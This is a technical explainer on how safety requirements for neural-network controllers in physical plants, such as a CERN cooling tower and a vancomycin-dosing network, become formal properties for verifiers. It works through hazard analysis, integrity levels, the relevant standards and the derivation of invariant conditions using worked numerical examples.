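# Turning safety requirements for neural-network controllers into properties a verifier can check

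## What is translated, and by whom

A neural-network controller is a trained neural network that computes the commands for a physical process, such as the speed of a fan or the torque of a motor. Engineers call the process the plant. When a wrong command could injure someone or destroy equipment, they want a proof that the network never issues one. A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof. It takes a network and an exact mathematical statement about it, called the verification property, and tries either to prove the statement for every allowed input or to find an input that makes it false.

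Safety requirements begin as sentences about hazards, such as "the water must not overheat" or "the aircraft must keep clear of other traffic". In practice, several people with quite different training turn each sentence into a mathematical property, working one after another. How useful the proof is depends on how well they do this, because it covers only the property as written and misses anything the sentence implied that the property leaves out.

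*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes a controller for a hot-rolling mill that was provably safe but stalled. The controller was an automatically synthesised heuristic, not a neural network. The mill thins steel in repeated passes, and the controller chooses how much to take off each time. It requested reductions of less than 1 mm, which count as no operation, so the rolling stopped. The safety proof was correct, but none of the eleven specifications in the catalogue required progress. One more specification would have flagged the fault by requiring the controller to ask for at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the rules allow a 1 mm pass.

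### A network in a closed loop

In a cooling tower, hot water runs down while a fan draws air up through it, and the cooled water collects in a basin. The controller reads the water temperature from a sensor and sets the fan speed. The controller and the tower, called the plant, form a closed loop because each command changes what the controller measures next. A neural-network controller computes the fan speed from the measurement using a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, with weights learned in training. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023) studied a preliminary network for a cooling tower at CERN's largest accelerator.

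Engineers often want a network because they already have a good controller but it is too slow. That controller is often model predictive control (MPC). At every control step, an MPC program uses a model to predict, from the plant's current state, what different sequences of future commands would do. It picks the sequence that minimizes some quantity, such as energy use, while satisfying the constraints. It then applies only the first command and solves the problem again at the next step. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) point out in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that this repeated solving strains small embedded computers. For linear plants, engineers can compute all the answers in advance and store them by region of the state space, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. A network trained on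 examples of MPC's outputs needs only a small, fixed amount of arithmetic at each step.

Replacing model predictive control (MPC) with a network that imitates it can greatly reduce computation time, though the saving varies. The impact wrench in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) needed a new torque command every millisecond. On a desktop processor, the MPC took 115.9 ms on average and the network took 0.24 ms. The network's slowest evaluation in that test took 1.64 ms, which exceeded the limit, but the team then ran the controller on a real wrench, using an embedded microcontroller, at the full thousand commands per second. In the voltage-tracking tests of *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026), the network took 5.3 µs and the MPC 7.2 µs, a reduction of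 only about 26%. Even when the saving is small, a network can be trained offline to imitate a version of MPC that is too slow to run in real time.

The drawback is that the network only approximates the controller it learned from. Benazet and colleagues simulated 35,000 runs of the wrench, and in 97.99% of them the network stayed within 2% of the MPC throughout. In the other 700 or so, it deviated further at some point. These deviations were not necessarily dangerous, but they mean that trust in the MPC does not automatically extend to the network. Alsmeier and colleagues treat the approximation error as a disturbance of known maximum size and design the MPC to tolerate it. They then derive conditions under which the MPC's guarantees also hold for the network.

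A network can inherit in this way only the limits that somebody wrote into the MPC, and those limits are themselves translations of safety requirements. In the wrench, a hammer that rebounds to the end of its groove causes vibrations that can harm the operator. Benazet and colleagues turned that into a bound of 2.11 radians on the angle between two rotating parts. They made the bound soft, letting the optimiser exceed it at a penalty, so that there would always be a solution. Even a perfect copy of that controller could therefore exceed the bound.

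Training can also hide a limit from reviewers. In a conventional design, the engineer often adds a block after the control law to clip the command to its permitted range. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, examined 62 controllers built in Simulink, a widely used block-diagram tool. Blocks from the family that includes such limiters appeared in 32.3% of the traditional controllers and 12.9% of the AI-enabled ones. They argue that the limits have moved into training, for instance as penalties in a reward function. The difference is weaker evidence than it appears, because 23 of the 31 AI-enabled models share one standard scaffold that contains no such block, and two of the three deep-neural-network models do have one. Still, where no block enforces a limit, reviewers cannot read it off the diagram, and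 someone has to state it separately before anyone can check it.

### Functional requirements and safety requirements

*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Fernández Adiego et al., 2025) distinguishes functional requirements, which state what the system should achieve, from safety requirements, which state what must not happen. Its example of a functional requirement is "The temperature should stabilize around 30°C", and its example of a safety requirement is "The temperature must never go above 60°C".

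A system can meet either the functional requirement or the safety requirement and fail the other. Water that stays at 45 °C all day violates only the functional requirement, while water that spikes once, briefly, to 65 °C and then settles at 30 °C violates only the safety requirement.

The functional sentence is vague, since "around" has no number attached and "stabilize" has no deadline. The safety sentence is also incomplete, though its number and the word "never" make this less obvious. A property that a verifier can check must also specify which temperature is meant (the water's or the sensor's reading), the starting conditions, the weather, and the time span. Most of what the specialists add to turn a requirement into a property is detail of this kind.

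A safety requirement is not usually available as a single written sentence. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), safety requirements for systems with learned components are spread over regulations, operating procedures, incident reports, expert knowledge and unwritten expectations.

### The three specialists and their process

Fink and colleagues describe the translation as the work of three people.

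The functional safety engineer comes first, and is trained to assess what can go wrong, how badly and how often, and which measures bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Engineers in this role talk about hazards, risks and mitigation, and much of their vocabulary comes from industrial standards. The engineer carries out a risk analysis with people who know the plant, then passes on a high-level safety requirement, such as the sentence about 60 °C.

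The control engineer restates this requirement as a control specification, using signals, units, limits, timing and assumptions about the plant. Fink and colleagues give the example "remain within safe temperature bounds", which is still not exact. Control engineers learn the mathematics of systems that change smoothly over time, and they have precise terms for good behaviour. A region is invariant if the plant, once inside it, stays inside. A temperature converges if it gets ever closer to its target. Asymptotic stability requires convergence and also requires that a plant that starts close to the target stays close on the way there. The control engineer also settles the functional requirements with the process engineers who know what the plant is for, and so usually works on safety and functional requirements at the same time.

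The last person involved is the formal-methods expert, who has a background in theoretical computer science and mathematical logic. This expert thinks in terms of preconditions and postconditions (if this holds before, that holds after) and traces, which are sequences of states. Logicians use "safety property" to mean that something bad never happens and "liveness property" to mean that something good eventually happens. The expert produces the verification property in the form the chosen tool accepts, which is equations for tools from control engineering and logical formulas for tools from computer science. Fink and colleagues note that many tools support only the types of requirement common in the field they came from, so the choice of tool limits what the property can express.

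Fink and colleagues draw the process as a pipeline from the high-level safety requirement to the control specification, then to the formal property, and then to a verification method, which also needs a model of the network and its plant. The next step is the question "Safe?", and a yes leads to deployment with monitoring. Two arrows marked "refine" turn the pipeline into a loop, because the specialists often have to repeat the process several times before the specification is both precise and valid.

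The three steps come from recent guidance on machine learning in safety-critical systems, supplemented by CERN's early experience. They are a recommended way of working, with no measurements of how teams fare with it. Anyone judging a finished proof can still use the division of labour to see which three documents to ask for and who should be able to explain each. The weak point is that neither the safety engineer nor the control engineer necessarily knows formal methods, so the people who understand the hazard may be unable to read the property that is supposed to exclude it.

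### What the verifier is asked

The simplest question for a verifier concerns the network alone. Write f for the function that the network computes. Choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the basic verification problem as the task of showing that

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y,

or in words, that for every input x in X the output f(x) lies in Y. For the cooling tower, X might contain all sensor readings with the water above 50 °C, and Y all fan speeds of at least 90%. The specialists' whole effort ends up in the choice of these two sets. In practice tools restrict the choice further. Many accept only a small neighbourhood around one fixed input as X, and an output set that linear inequalities can describe as Y.

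Testing cannot settle such a question, because X contains a practically infinite number of inputs and tests can try only some of them. Many verifiers instead take the whole set and compute, layer by layer, a region guaranteed to contain every value the network can produce from it. If the final region fits inside Y, the property holds. Otherwise, the network may violate the property, or the region may just be larger than the true set of outputs. The verifier can then split X into smaller pieces and check each one, or search for a specific input that violates the property.

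A verifier may prove the property, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside Y), return "unknown", or run out of time. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does, and complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that isn't there. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete, so an "unknown" from them is not evidence that the property holds or that it fails.

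In the 2026 edition of the annual competition for these tools, a correct proof or a correct counterexample earned 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. When two tools gave conflicting results, the one that reported a violation had to produce a valid counterexample, which the organisers could check by running the network on that input. Counterexamples are also useful to control engineers, who can look at a concrete set of sensor readings without knowing any logic. Because of rounding, an input whose output lies extremely close to the boundary of Y can count as a violation on one computer and not on another.

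### One evaluation, or the whole loop

The fan property above is static, meaning that it relates the network's inputs to its outputs in a single evaluation. The sentence about 60 °C concerns the water's temperature over time. A network could command 90% fan speed every time the water passes 50 °C, as the static property requires, and the water could still reach 60 °C on a hot afternoon because the fan is too weak.

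A temporal property describes the behaviour of the closed loop, and checking it takes a model of the plant as well as the network. If x_t is the state of the plant at step t and u_t the command, then

u_t = f(x_t) and x_{t+1} = f_plant(x_t, u_t),

and the safety requirement becomes the demand that x_t stay inside a safe set at every step. Errors in the computed regions now feed into the next step and can grow from one to the next. Fink and colleagues describe a common simplification, which is to check only a limited number of steps.

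*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives a full example of such a property in a cruise-control benchmark. Two cars drive at about 30 m/s, the one in front suddenly brakes, and the network in the car behind must keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. The safe distance is 10 m plus the distance the rear car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its own speed. The property also fixes the ranges of starting positions and speeds, how hard the front car brakes, and the 0.1 s interval between commands. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, proved the property in about three seconds. The proof does not cover what happens after the five seconds, or a front car that brakes harder than specified.

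CORA verified 14 of the 23 benchmark instances that Sasaki and colleagues list for it, falsified 7 and left 2 unknown. One of the unknowns was a spacecraft-docking task. Simulated runs looked stable, but that doesn't prove the controller is safe, and the computed region of possible states grew too large to settle the question.

In one of the 14 successes, a task to balance a pole on a moving cart, CORA completed the proof only after its developers shrank the range of starting states to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions. The proof covers less than 3% of the original starting states by volume. An asterisk in the results table marks the change.

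## From a hazard to a safety requirement with numbers

The functional safety engineer starts with the plant and the people near it, often before anyone has chosen a controller. Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industry. The same definitions appear in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

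The engineer identifies the hazards, estimates the risk of each and compares it with the risk the operator will tolerate. If the risk is too high, the best remedy is to design the hazard out. For example, a heater too weak to bring the water to 60 °C needs no protection against overheating. Where that isn't possible, the engineer adds a safety function, which is an action that brings the plant to a safe state or keeps it in one when a specific hazardous event threatens. The engineer then works out how reliable and how fast the function has to be.

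### One hazard worked through

The plant in the following example resembles the cooling tower above, but all the numbers are invented. A real study would take them from plant data and the operator's risk criteria.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant pipe by pipe and combines each quantity, such as flow or temperature, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". One line of the study might read:

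> The cooling water at the compressor inlet can get too hot if the fan stops or runs too slowly in hot weather. Above 60 °C, the hose fails and scalds anyone beside it. The safeguard is an alarm, after which the operator stops the compressor.

Next comes the risk. CERN's engineers use layers of protection analysis (LOPA), a method that IEC 61511 recommends, according to Fink and Fernández Adiego (2023), in *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS*. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the initial fault by the probability that each existing safeguard fails, and by the probability that someone is in the way. Suppose that the fan control lets the water overheat once in ten years, that the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and that someone stands beside the hose a fifth of the time. Then the expected frequency of injury is

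0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 per year.

If the operator tolerates one such injury in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 per year, the new safety function may fail with a probability of at most 0.00001 / 0.002 = 0.005, or once in every 200 times the plant needs it.

IEC 61508 sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, SIL 1 covers failure probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, SIL 2 from 0.01 to 0.001, SIL 3 from 0.001 to 0.0001, and SIL 4 from 0.0001 to 0.00001. The compressor needs a SIL 2 function, but easily overlooked details can change the required level. If the alarm shares a sensor with the fan controller, one broken sensor disables both, so the analyst cannot count the alarm as a separate safeguard. The injury frequency then rises to 0.02 per year, the allowed failure probability drops to 0.0005, and the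 function has to meet SIL 3.

The engineer also has to choose the safe state. Stopping the compressor removes the source of heat even if the fan has failed, so the safe state is "compressor off", and the safety function is to stop the compressor when the water gets too hot. Running the fan at full speed is a worse choice because a broken fan may have caused the overheating.

The requirement also needs a response time. The process safety time is the interval between the initial fault and the hazardous event if no safety function acts. Without cooling, this water warms by at most 2 °C per minute, so it takes at least 15 minutes to get from its normal 30 °C to 60 °C. The engineer sets the trip, the reading at which the function acts, at 55 °C. The sensor may read 1 °C too low, so the water may be at 56 °C when the function acts. Heat left in the pipes will add 2 °C after the compressor stops,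 so the compressor has to stop before the water passes 58 °C. Warming from 56 °C to 58 °C takes at least 60 seconds, and in that time the sensor has to respond, the logic has to run and the switch has to open. The engineer asks for a response within 30 seconds to keep a margin.

The requirement now reads:

> In every operating mode of the tower, if the measured water temperature at the compressor inlet reaches 55 °C while the compressor is running, the protection system shall stop the compressor within 30 seconds to keep the inlet water at or below 60 °C. The probability of failure on demand shall be at most 0.005 (SIL 2). If the temperature signal is missing or invalid, the system shall stop the compressor. Only an operator may reset it.

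### What an integrity level measures

An integrity level applies to the whole chain from sensor to actuator. Fink and Fernández Adiego show a fault tree, a diagram that combines the failure probabilities of components, for a conventional safety system at CERN. The whole system has a failure probability of 0.0057. The PLC, the industrial computer that runs the logic, contributes only 0.000095 of that, less than 2%, and the sensors, relays and actuators contribute most of the rest. A single position sensor has a failure probability of 0.034, which alone would meet only SIL 1. The complete system falls within SIL 2 but would miss the illustration's target of 0.005, so a requirement should state the number as well as the level.

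Calculations like this cover random hardware failures. A network that computes too low a fan speed for some combination of temperatures will do so every time that combination occurs. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, one with a definite cause that only a change to the design or the procedures can remove. The standard controls systematic failures mainly by prescribing development and checking methods, which become stricter as the SIL rises. A team therefore can't derive a SIL from a network's test accuracy.

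TR 5469 also describes a statistical route, in which engineers treat the network's output as random and estimate its error from tests. To show with 95% confidence that a failure probability is at most 0.005, a team needs about 600 independent test demands without a failure. For 0.0005, it needs about 6,000. Simulation makes it practical to run that many tests, but the estimate is valid only if the tests resemble the demands that will occur in the real plant, which is hard to establish for rare events such as overheating.

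A verification property avoids that difficulty because it covers every input in a stated set, however rare. But the proof doesn't give a probability, so to connect it to the target of 0.005, someone has to estimate how often the plant will leave that set and how often the equipment around the network will break.

### Who carries the safety requirement

The requirement for the compressor does not mention a network. Before going further, the engineers have to decide whether the network must keep people safe or whether a conventional protection function will do that, leaving the network with only functional requirements. This decision affects every later property more than any other decision does.

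If the network itself has to meet the safety requirement, the engineers need the temporal property of the closed loop that the water stays at or below 60 °C from every permitted starting state, in all weather and in every mode. They also have to cover failed sensors and check the program that runs on the plant's computer, because no other function will catch a mistake.

If a conventional trip implements the safety requirement, the safety property concerns a comparison with 55 °C and a timer. CERN's engineers already check such PLC programs against their specifications with PLCverif, an open-source tool that CERN developed. The network then has to hold the water near 30 °C and save energy. If it does that badly, the compressor stops and the plant loses production, but nobody is scalded. CERN's idea for its own cooling towers was to replace the model predictive controller with a network, which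 is an ordinary control role. Fink and Fernández Adiego note that CERN had not yet deployed the network.

Even then the network affects safety, because its mistakes determine how often the trip has to act. The illustration assumed that the fan control would let the water overheat once in ten years, but a poorly trained network might do so twice a year. The trip would then have to be twenty times as reliable, with a failure probability of 0.00025. IEC 61508 would also grade it on a different scale, in dangerous failures per hour, because the plant would need it more than once a year. A proof that the network keeps the water below 55 °C throughout its operating domain can help, since then only conditions outside the domain and broken equipment can trigger the trip. But the proof has limited value in the risk calculation, because IEC 61511 does not let analysts assume that a control system built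 outside the standard fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years).

TR 5469 also describes two intermediate designs. In one, a conventional supervisor restricts the network's commands to a safe range. In the other, a monitor detects trouble and hands control to a simpler back-up controller. The safety property then concerns the supervisor, or the monitor together with its back-up, and the network may need no safety property of its own. If the supervisor's permitted range is very narrow, the network can do little except copy the supervisor, and there is little point in having the network. Fixed limits on the command also tend to fail for plants with inertia, where an unsafe outcome can already be unavoidable even though the latest command looks harmless. The back-up therefore has to take over while it can still reach a safe state, and the control engineer has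 to work out when that is.

TR 5469 classifies these arrangements by usage level. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Example for the cooling tower |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make automated decisions | A network decides when to stop the compressor |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network flags a drifting temperature sensor |
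| B1, B2 | Used only while developing the safety system (B1 if the resulting function can make automated decisions, B2 if not) | An offline tool proposes trip settings |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network sets the fan speed and so affects how often the trip acts |
| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it | A network forecasts the electricity bill on a separate computer |

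A second scale classifies the technology by how well engineers can assess it. Existing functional-safety standards are enough to assess Class I technology fully. Class II technology needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. A network's software libraries may be in Class I while the trained network itself is in Class II or III. TR 5469 offers no adequate set of methods for Class III technology at any level from A1 to C. A network that only sets the fan speed can affect how often the trip acts, so it still has to qualify for Class II. A property that a verifier can check may help it qualify, since the test for Class II is whether engineers can identify the safety properties and ways to satisfy them. At levels A1 to C, the scheme also permits learning only during development, which suits verification because a proof applies to one fixed set of weights.

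For a process plant with a simple safe state, a conventional trip is the better choice today. Where testing a network is especially difficult, TR 5469 suggests redesigning the system so that the risk no longer depends on the network, which moves the network to level C. This is not always possible. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot be made safe by switching it off, as a compressor can. In one of TR 5469's examples, a warehouse robot is safe when standing still, but it relies on a level A1 neural network to turn camera images into the distances that determine when it stops.

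### What the standards cover

None of the published standards gives a complete procedure for a neural-network controller. Fink and colleagues point out that IEC 61511 does not currently consider neural networks in the systems that carry out safety functions. According to TR 5469, mature functional-safety standards generally do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists one AI technique, for correcting faults, but advises against it at SIL 2 and above. The committee is reviewing that entry.

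TR 5469 is informative, so nobody can certify a system against it. It is useful mainly for its classification and its account of what goes wrong. When engineers train a network, the choice of training data partly replaces the written specification, so reviewers have no individual statements to trace a behaviour to. A verification property restores one such statement. TR 5469 says that some level of formal proof is possible, but hardly for a whole AI application, because the executable code is so large. This objection is weaker for a small controller network than for the camera-based networks in the report's two worked examples.

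For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, applies wherever engineers can foreseeably assign safety requirements to an AI system. It covers controllers as well as perception, and its introduction gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. Its drafting committee considered it impossible to set detailed requirements for such a wide range of uses, so the document focuses on how to build a safety argument for each project.

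The document closest to verification is ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), a full international standard on selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties. A robustness property limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. This is useful against sensor noise, but it can't replace the safety requirement, because a network that commands 10% fan speed at every temperature is perfectly robust and would still let the water boil.

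ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is still being drafted, will be more binding than TR 5469, because a technical specification can contain requirements and a technical report cannot. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. Its scope is much the same as that of TR 5469, and DIN's German project entry for Part 1 (*Artificial intelligence*) describes it as a companion to the existing functional-safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, reports that AI experts and functional-safety experts are writing it in a joint working group. ISO/IEC's project entries for Part 1 (*Artificial intelligence*) and Part 2 show only that the committee registered them on 6 May 2024. The entry for Part 3 shows that the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. That is the latest recorded step for any of the three parts, so a supplier who claims conformity with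 TS 22440 can currently mean only conformity with a draft.

Another project, an international standard for AI safety in cars, starts from failure rates. 王 (2026) reports in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* that Chinese authorities have approved work on the standard, with Chinese and American co-leaders. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, cites a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would divide among AI subsystems and driving scenarios. The least strict level in IEC 61508 for a function in continuous use allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, though Li's figure may also count harmless failures.

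Fink and colleagues write that the standards recommend their three-step process, and name ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC 24029 and TR 5469. These documents support the claim only in part. TR 5469 follows IEC 61508's sequence of phases, from hazard analysis through overall safety requirements and their allocation to software requirements. This sequence runs in the same direction as the three-step process, but TR 5469 does not assign the phases to the three professions. The most likely origin of the process is clause 9.4 of ISO/PAS 8800, titled "General workflow for deriving safety requirements". However, ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to other standards, so it cannot be the source of the whole sequence. The stated scope of ISO/IEC 24029-2 matches only the formal-methods expert's step, and only for robustness. The three-role process is therefore probably Fink and colleagues' own synthesis.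 It is a sensible way to organise the work, but a team would need to check clause 9.4 before telling an auditor that the standards require it.

### What to hand to the control engineer

Before the safety engineer passes the requirement on, it should contain:

- the hazardous event, and the exact place where the limit applies. In the illustration this is the compressor inlet, where the hose is. If nobody records that, the control engineer may limit the temperature at whichever sensor the network happens to read.
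- the limit with its unit, and whether it refers to the true value or the measured one. The illustration needs both, 60 °C for the water and 55 °C for the reading.
- the safe state and the action that reaches it.
- the deadline, with the events that start and stop the clock.
- the operating modes and conditions. CERN's towers have three modes (ventilation, showering and bypass), and a requirement that mentions fan speed has to state which of them it covers.
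- the assumed causes and how often they occur, because a new controller can change both.
- the integrity level and the target probability behind it.
- the response to missing or invalid signals, and the conditions for a restart.
- the part of the system that carries the requirement.
- a reference to the line in the hazard study, so that reviewers can trace the requirement back.

Short requirements tend to leave out the conditions first. Fink and colleagues' sentence about 60 °C omits them, and their phrase "remain within safe temperature bounds" omits the number too. TR 5469 describes a similar difficulty with the goal of detecting all pedestrians, because engineers still have to define every case that counts, such as a person in a wheelchair.

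The assumed causes are also easy to lose track of, because they appear in the risk calculation and not in the requirement. If a network later replaces the conventional fan controller, the assumed rate of one overheating in ten years may no longer hold. The trip could then meet its written requirement of 0.005 while the risk of injury exceeds what the operator agreed to tolerate.

The integrity level disappears at the next step, because a property of the form "for every input in X, the output lies in Y" cannot express a probability. The target of 0.005 still determines how often technicians must test the sensors, how independent the reviewers must be and how thoroughly the team must justify its trust in the verifier, so the team has to record the target next to the property.

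## From the safety requirement to a condition on the controller

The control engineer starts with a requirement about the plant, such as a limit on the water temperature. The network computes only fan commands, so the engineer splits the requirement into a condition on those commands and a list of assumptions about the plant. Together, the condition and the assumptions must imply the original requirement. Someone must prove this separately, because the network verifier checks only the condition.

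### Signals, ranges and timing

Every signal needs a physical meaning, a unit and a range. A fan command of 0.6 could mean 60% of full speed or 60% of full power. A fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so 60% of full power is about 84% of full speed.

The names of commands can also be misleading. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer found an example in a highway driving benchmark, described in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025). In the written specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the supplied simulator setup, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5, and a second controller then adjusts the car's speed towards that target. A car driving at 10 with a target of 20 would therefore speed up to 15 when told to "brake". Conditions derived from the written specification did not apply to the networks supplied with the benchmark, so the team trained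 new networks.

The engineer also has to bound the operating domain, for instance to water between 5 °C and 30 °C with the tower in ventilation mode. If the domain is too wide, it may include states in which no command can prevent harm, such as a car already too close to stop, in which case every controller fails the property. A narrow domain makes the proof easier but less useful. The network's training range also matters, because training does not constrain the network's outputs far outside that range.

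The remaining choices are how often the controller runs, how long a command takes to take effect, how large sensor errors can be, and how hard disturbances can push the plant. A small example can show exactly how each choice affects the proof.

### A worked illustration

The numbers here are invented, and 30 °C is a hard limit on the water temperature T. Between one sample and the next, the water warms by at most 0.5 °C. At the 2 °C per minute of the compressor example, that corresponds to a sample every 15 seconds. A fan command u between 0 and 1 removes 0.8u °C over the same interval. So

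T_{t+1} ≤ T_t + 0.5 − 0.8u_t.

This line is the whole plant model. The 0.5 stands for everything the engineer cannot control. The 0.8u term makes cooling proportional to the command, which is a simplification.

The water will be at or below 30 °C at the next sample if T_t + 0.5 − 0.8u_t ≤ 30. Solving for the command gives the controller's duty:

u_t ≥ (T_t − 29.5) / 0.8.

Up to 29.5 °C, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any fan command satisfies the condition. The command must be at least 0.25 at 29.7 °C and at least 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 at 30 °C. The fan can deliver that, so the condition can always be met. If the water could warm by 0.9 °C per sample, the condition at 30 °C would be u ≥ 1.125, which no fan command satisfies. The engineer would then need a bigger fan or a domain that excludes such heat.

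The proof that the limit holds forever is by induction:

- At the start, T_0 ≤ 30 by assumption.
- Suppose T_t ≤ 30 and the controller fulfils its duty. Then T_{t+1} ≤ T_t + 0.5 − 0.8u_t ≤ 30.

The second step applies again at every later sample, so the water never exceeds 30 °C at those times. If the heating and cooling rates are constant between samples, the temperature changes linearly and cannot exceed 30 °C there either. This argument turns a temporal requirement with no time limit into a static condition on the network.

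The condition is also as weak as possible, because any smaller command could let the water pass 30 °C at the next sample. The network can therefore save energy whenever the water isn't at risk of passing the limit.

**Sensor error.** If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 °C in either direction, the true temperature may be as high as m + 0.1 when the network sees a reading m. Applying the first condition to the reading ignores this error and gives a false proof. For example, if the water is at 30 °C and the sensor reads 29.9 °C, the condition allows u = 0.5, and the water can reach 30 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 30.1 °C.

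The corrected condition uses the highest true temperature that is compatible with the reading:

| Reading m | Smallest permitted command |
|---|---|
| up to 29.4 °C | 0 |
| 29.4 to 29.9 °C | (m − 29.4) / 0.8 |
| 29.9 to 30.1 °C | 0.625 |

The last row is constant because the induction guarantees that the true temperature is at most 30 °C, whatever the sensor shows. An engineer who missed this would extend the sloping line and require 0.875 at a reading of 30.1 °C. The proof would still be correct, but the requirement would reject safe networks.

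**Delay.** Even with a perfect sensor, a controller that satisfies the condition at every sample can violate the requirement if each command takes effect one sample late. For example, the water is at 29.5 °C with the fan off, and the controller commands 0, as the condition permits. One sample later, the water is at 30.0 °C and the controller commands 0.625. But the earlier command of 0 applies during the next interval, so the water reaches 30.5 °C and the requirement fails. A computer that occasionally skips a sample causes the same failure.

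The engineer can repair the condition by looking two samples ahead. The command must then start to rise at 29.0 °C, following (T − 29) / 0.8, and reach 0.625 at 29.5 °C. It may stay at 0.625 at higher temperatures. The starting assumption must also change so that, if the fan is off, the water starts at or below 29.5 °C. A start at 30 °C is no longer acceptable because the first command would come too late.

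All of these numbers are assumptions about a physical plant, and they can become false after the proof is finished. A slipping belt might reduce 0.8u to 0.6u, and a command of 0.625 at 30 °C would then let the water rise to 30.125 °C. A monitor can check for this while the plant runs. With a sensor error of 0.1 °C and no delay, the reading can rise by at most 0.7 − 0.8u from one step to the next if the assumptions hold. A larger rise means the proof no longer applies and a back-up should take over.

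### The same pattern in drug dosing

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, derived a condition of the same kind for a neural network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. After a dose, the concentration in the blood rises to a peak and then falls. In their model, the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. If c is the current concentration and f(c) the dose that the network chooses, the condition is

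c + k·f(c) ≤ C_safe,

where k depends on how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug and on the volume it spreads through. It has the same form as T + 0.5 − 0.8u ≤ 30. They used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, to prove that the condition keeps the concentration within the limit for any number of doses. A separate verifier then checked the condition on the network.

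The proof assumes that doses are far enough apart for each to reach its peak before the next is given. Otherwise the measured concentration would not yet include the full effect of the last dose, and the argument would fail just as it does with the delayed fan.

The published equations also have a gap. The theorem lets a patient start with some of the drug already in the blood, but the total it bounds includes only the controller's own doses, so strictly it covers only patients who start with none. The gap looks easy to close if the leftover drug is already declining, but checking the network with a verifier could not reveal it, because the gap is in the argument that the condition implies the requirement, which such a tool does not check. The study demonstrates the method. The team trained the network on synthetic data and did not evaluate how well it doses.

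### Control envelopes and VerSAILLE

Deriving the condition by hand works when the plant model fits on one line. It is harder for cars and aircraft, which keep moving between samples and whose safe commands depend on several variables at once. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives a general method for such plants, called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope, which assigns to each state the set of commands that keep the plant safe. A controller may pick any command in that set, so a single safety proof covers every controller that stays inside the envelope.

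The method has four steps.

1. The engineer writes the loop as a program in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. The safety claim has the form

   start → [(control; plant)*] safe.

Here "control" picks any command in the envelope, and "plant" follows the differential equations until the next decision. The star means the two alternate any number of times, and the brackets mean "safe" holds after every possible run.

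2. The engineer proves the claim in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, or takes a proven envelope from the literature. The proof needs an invariant region, which in the fan illustration is T ≤ 30.

3. A procedure called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the new command. The formula is true exactly for commands with a safety proof behind them. Engineers call it the controller monitor, since a computer can also evaluate it while the plant is running.

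4. A verifier checks that, for every state in the invariant, the network's command satisfies the monitor.

If the last check succeeds, Teuber and colleagues' main theorem implies that the envelope's guarantee also holds for the plant when the network controls it, with no time limit.

Prebet and colleagues illustrate the steps with a deliberately simple car. Its position p must stay positive, and the controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every τ seconds. The envelope allows any v with p + τv > 0. The network f therefore has to satisfy

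p > 0 ⇒ p + τ·f(p) > 0.

For the fan, the corresponding statement is T ≤ 30 ⇒ T + 0.5 − 0.8·f(T) ≤ 30.

Engineers can also limit the check to the range of values on which they trained the network. The method does this by adding the range to the plant model, so the proof doesn't cover runs that leave it. This is sound, but the guarantee then depends on the plant staying within the range, which someone has to justify separately.

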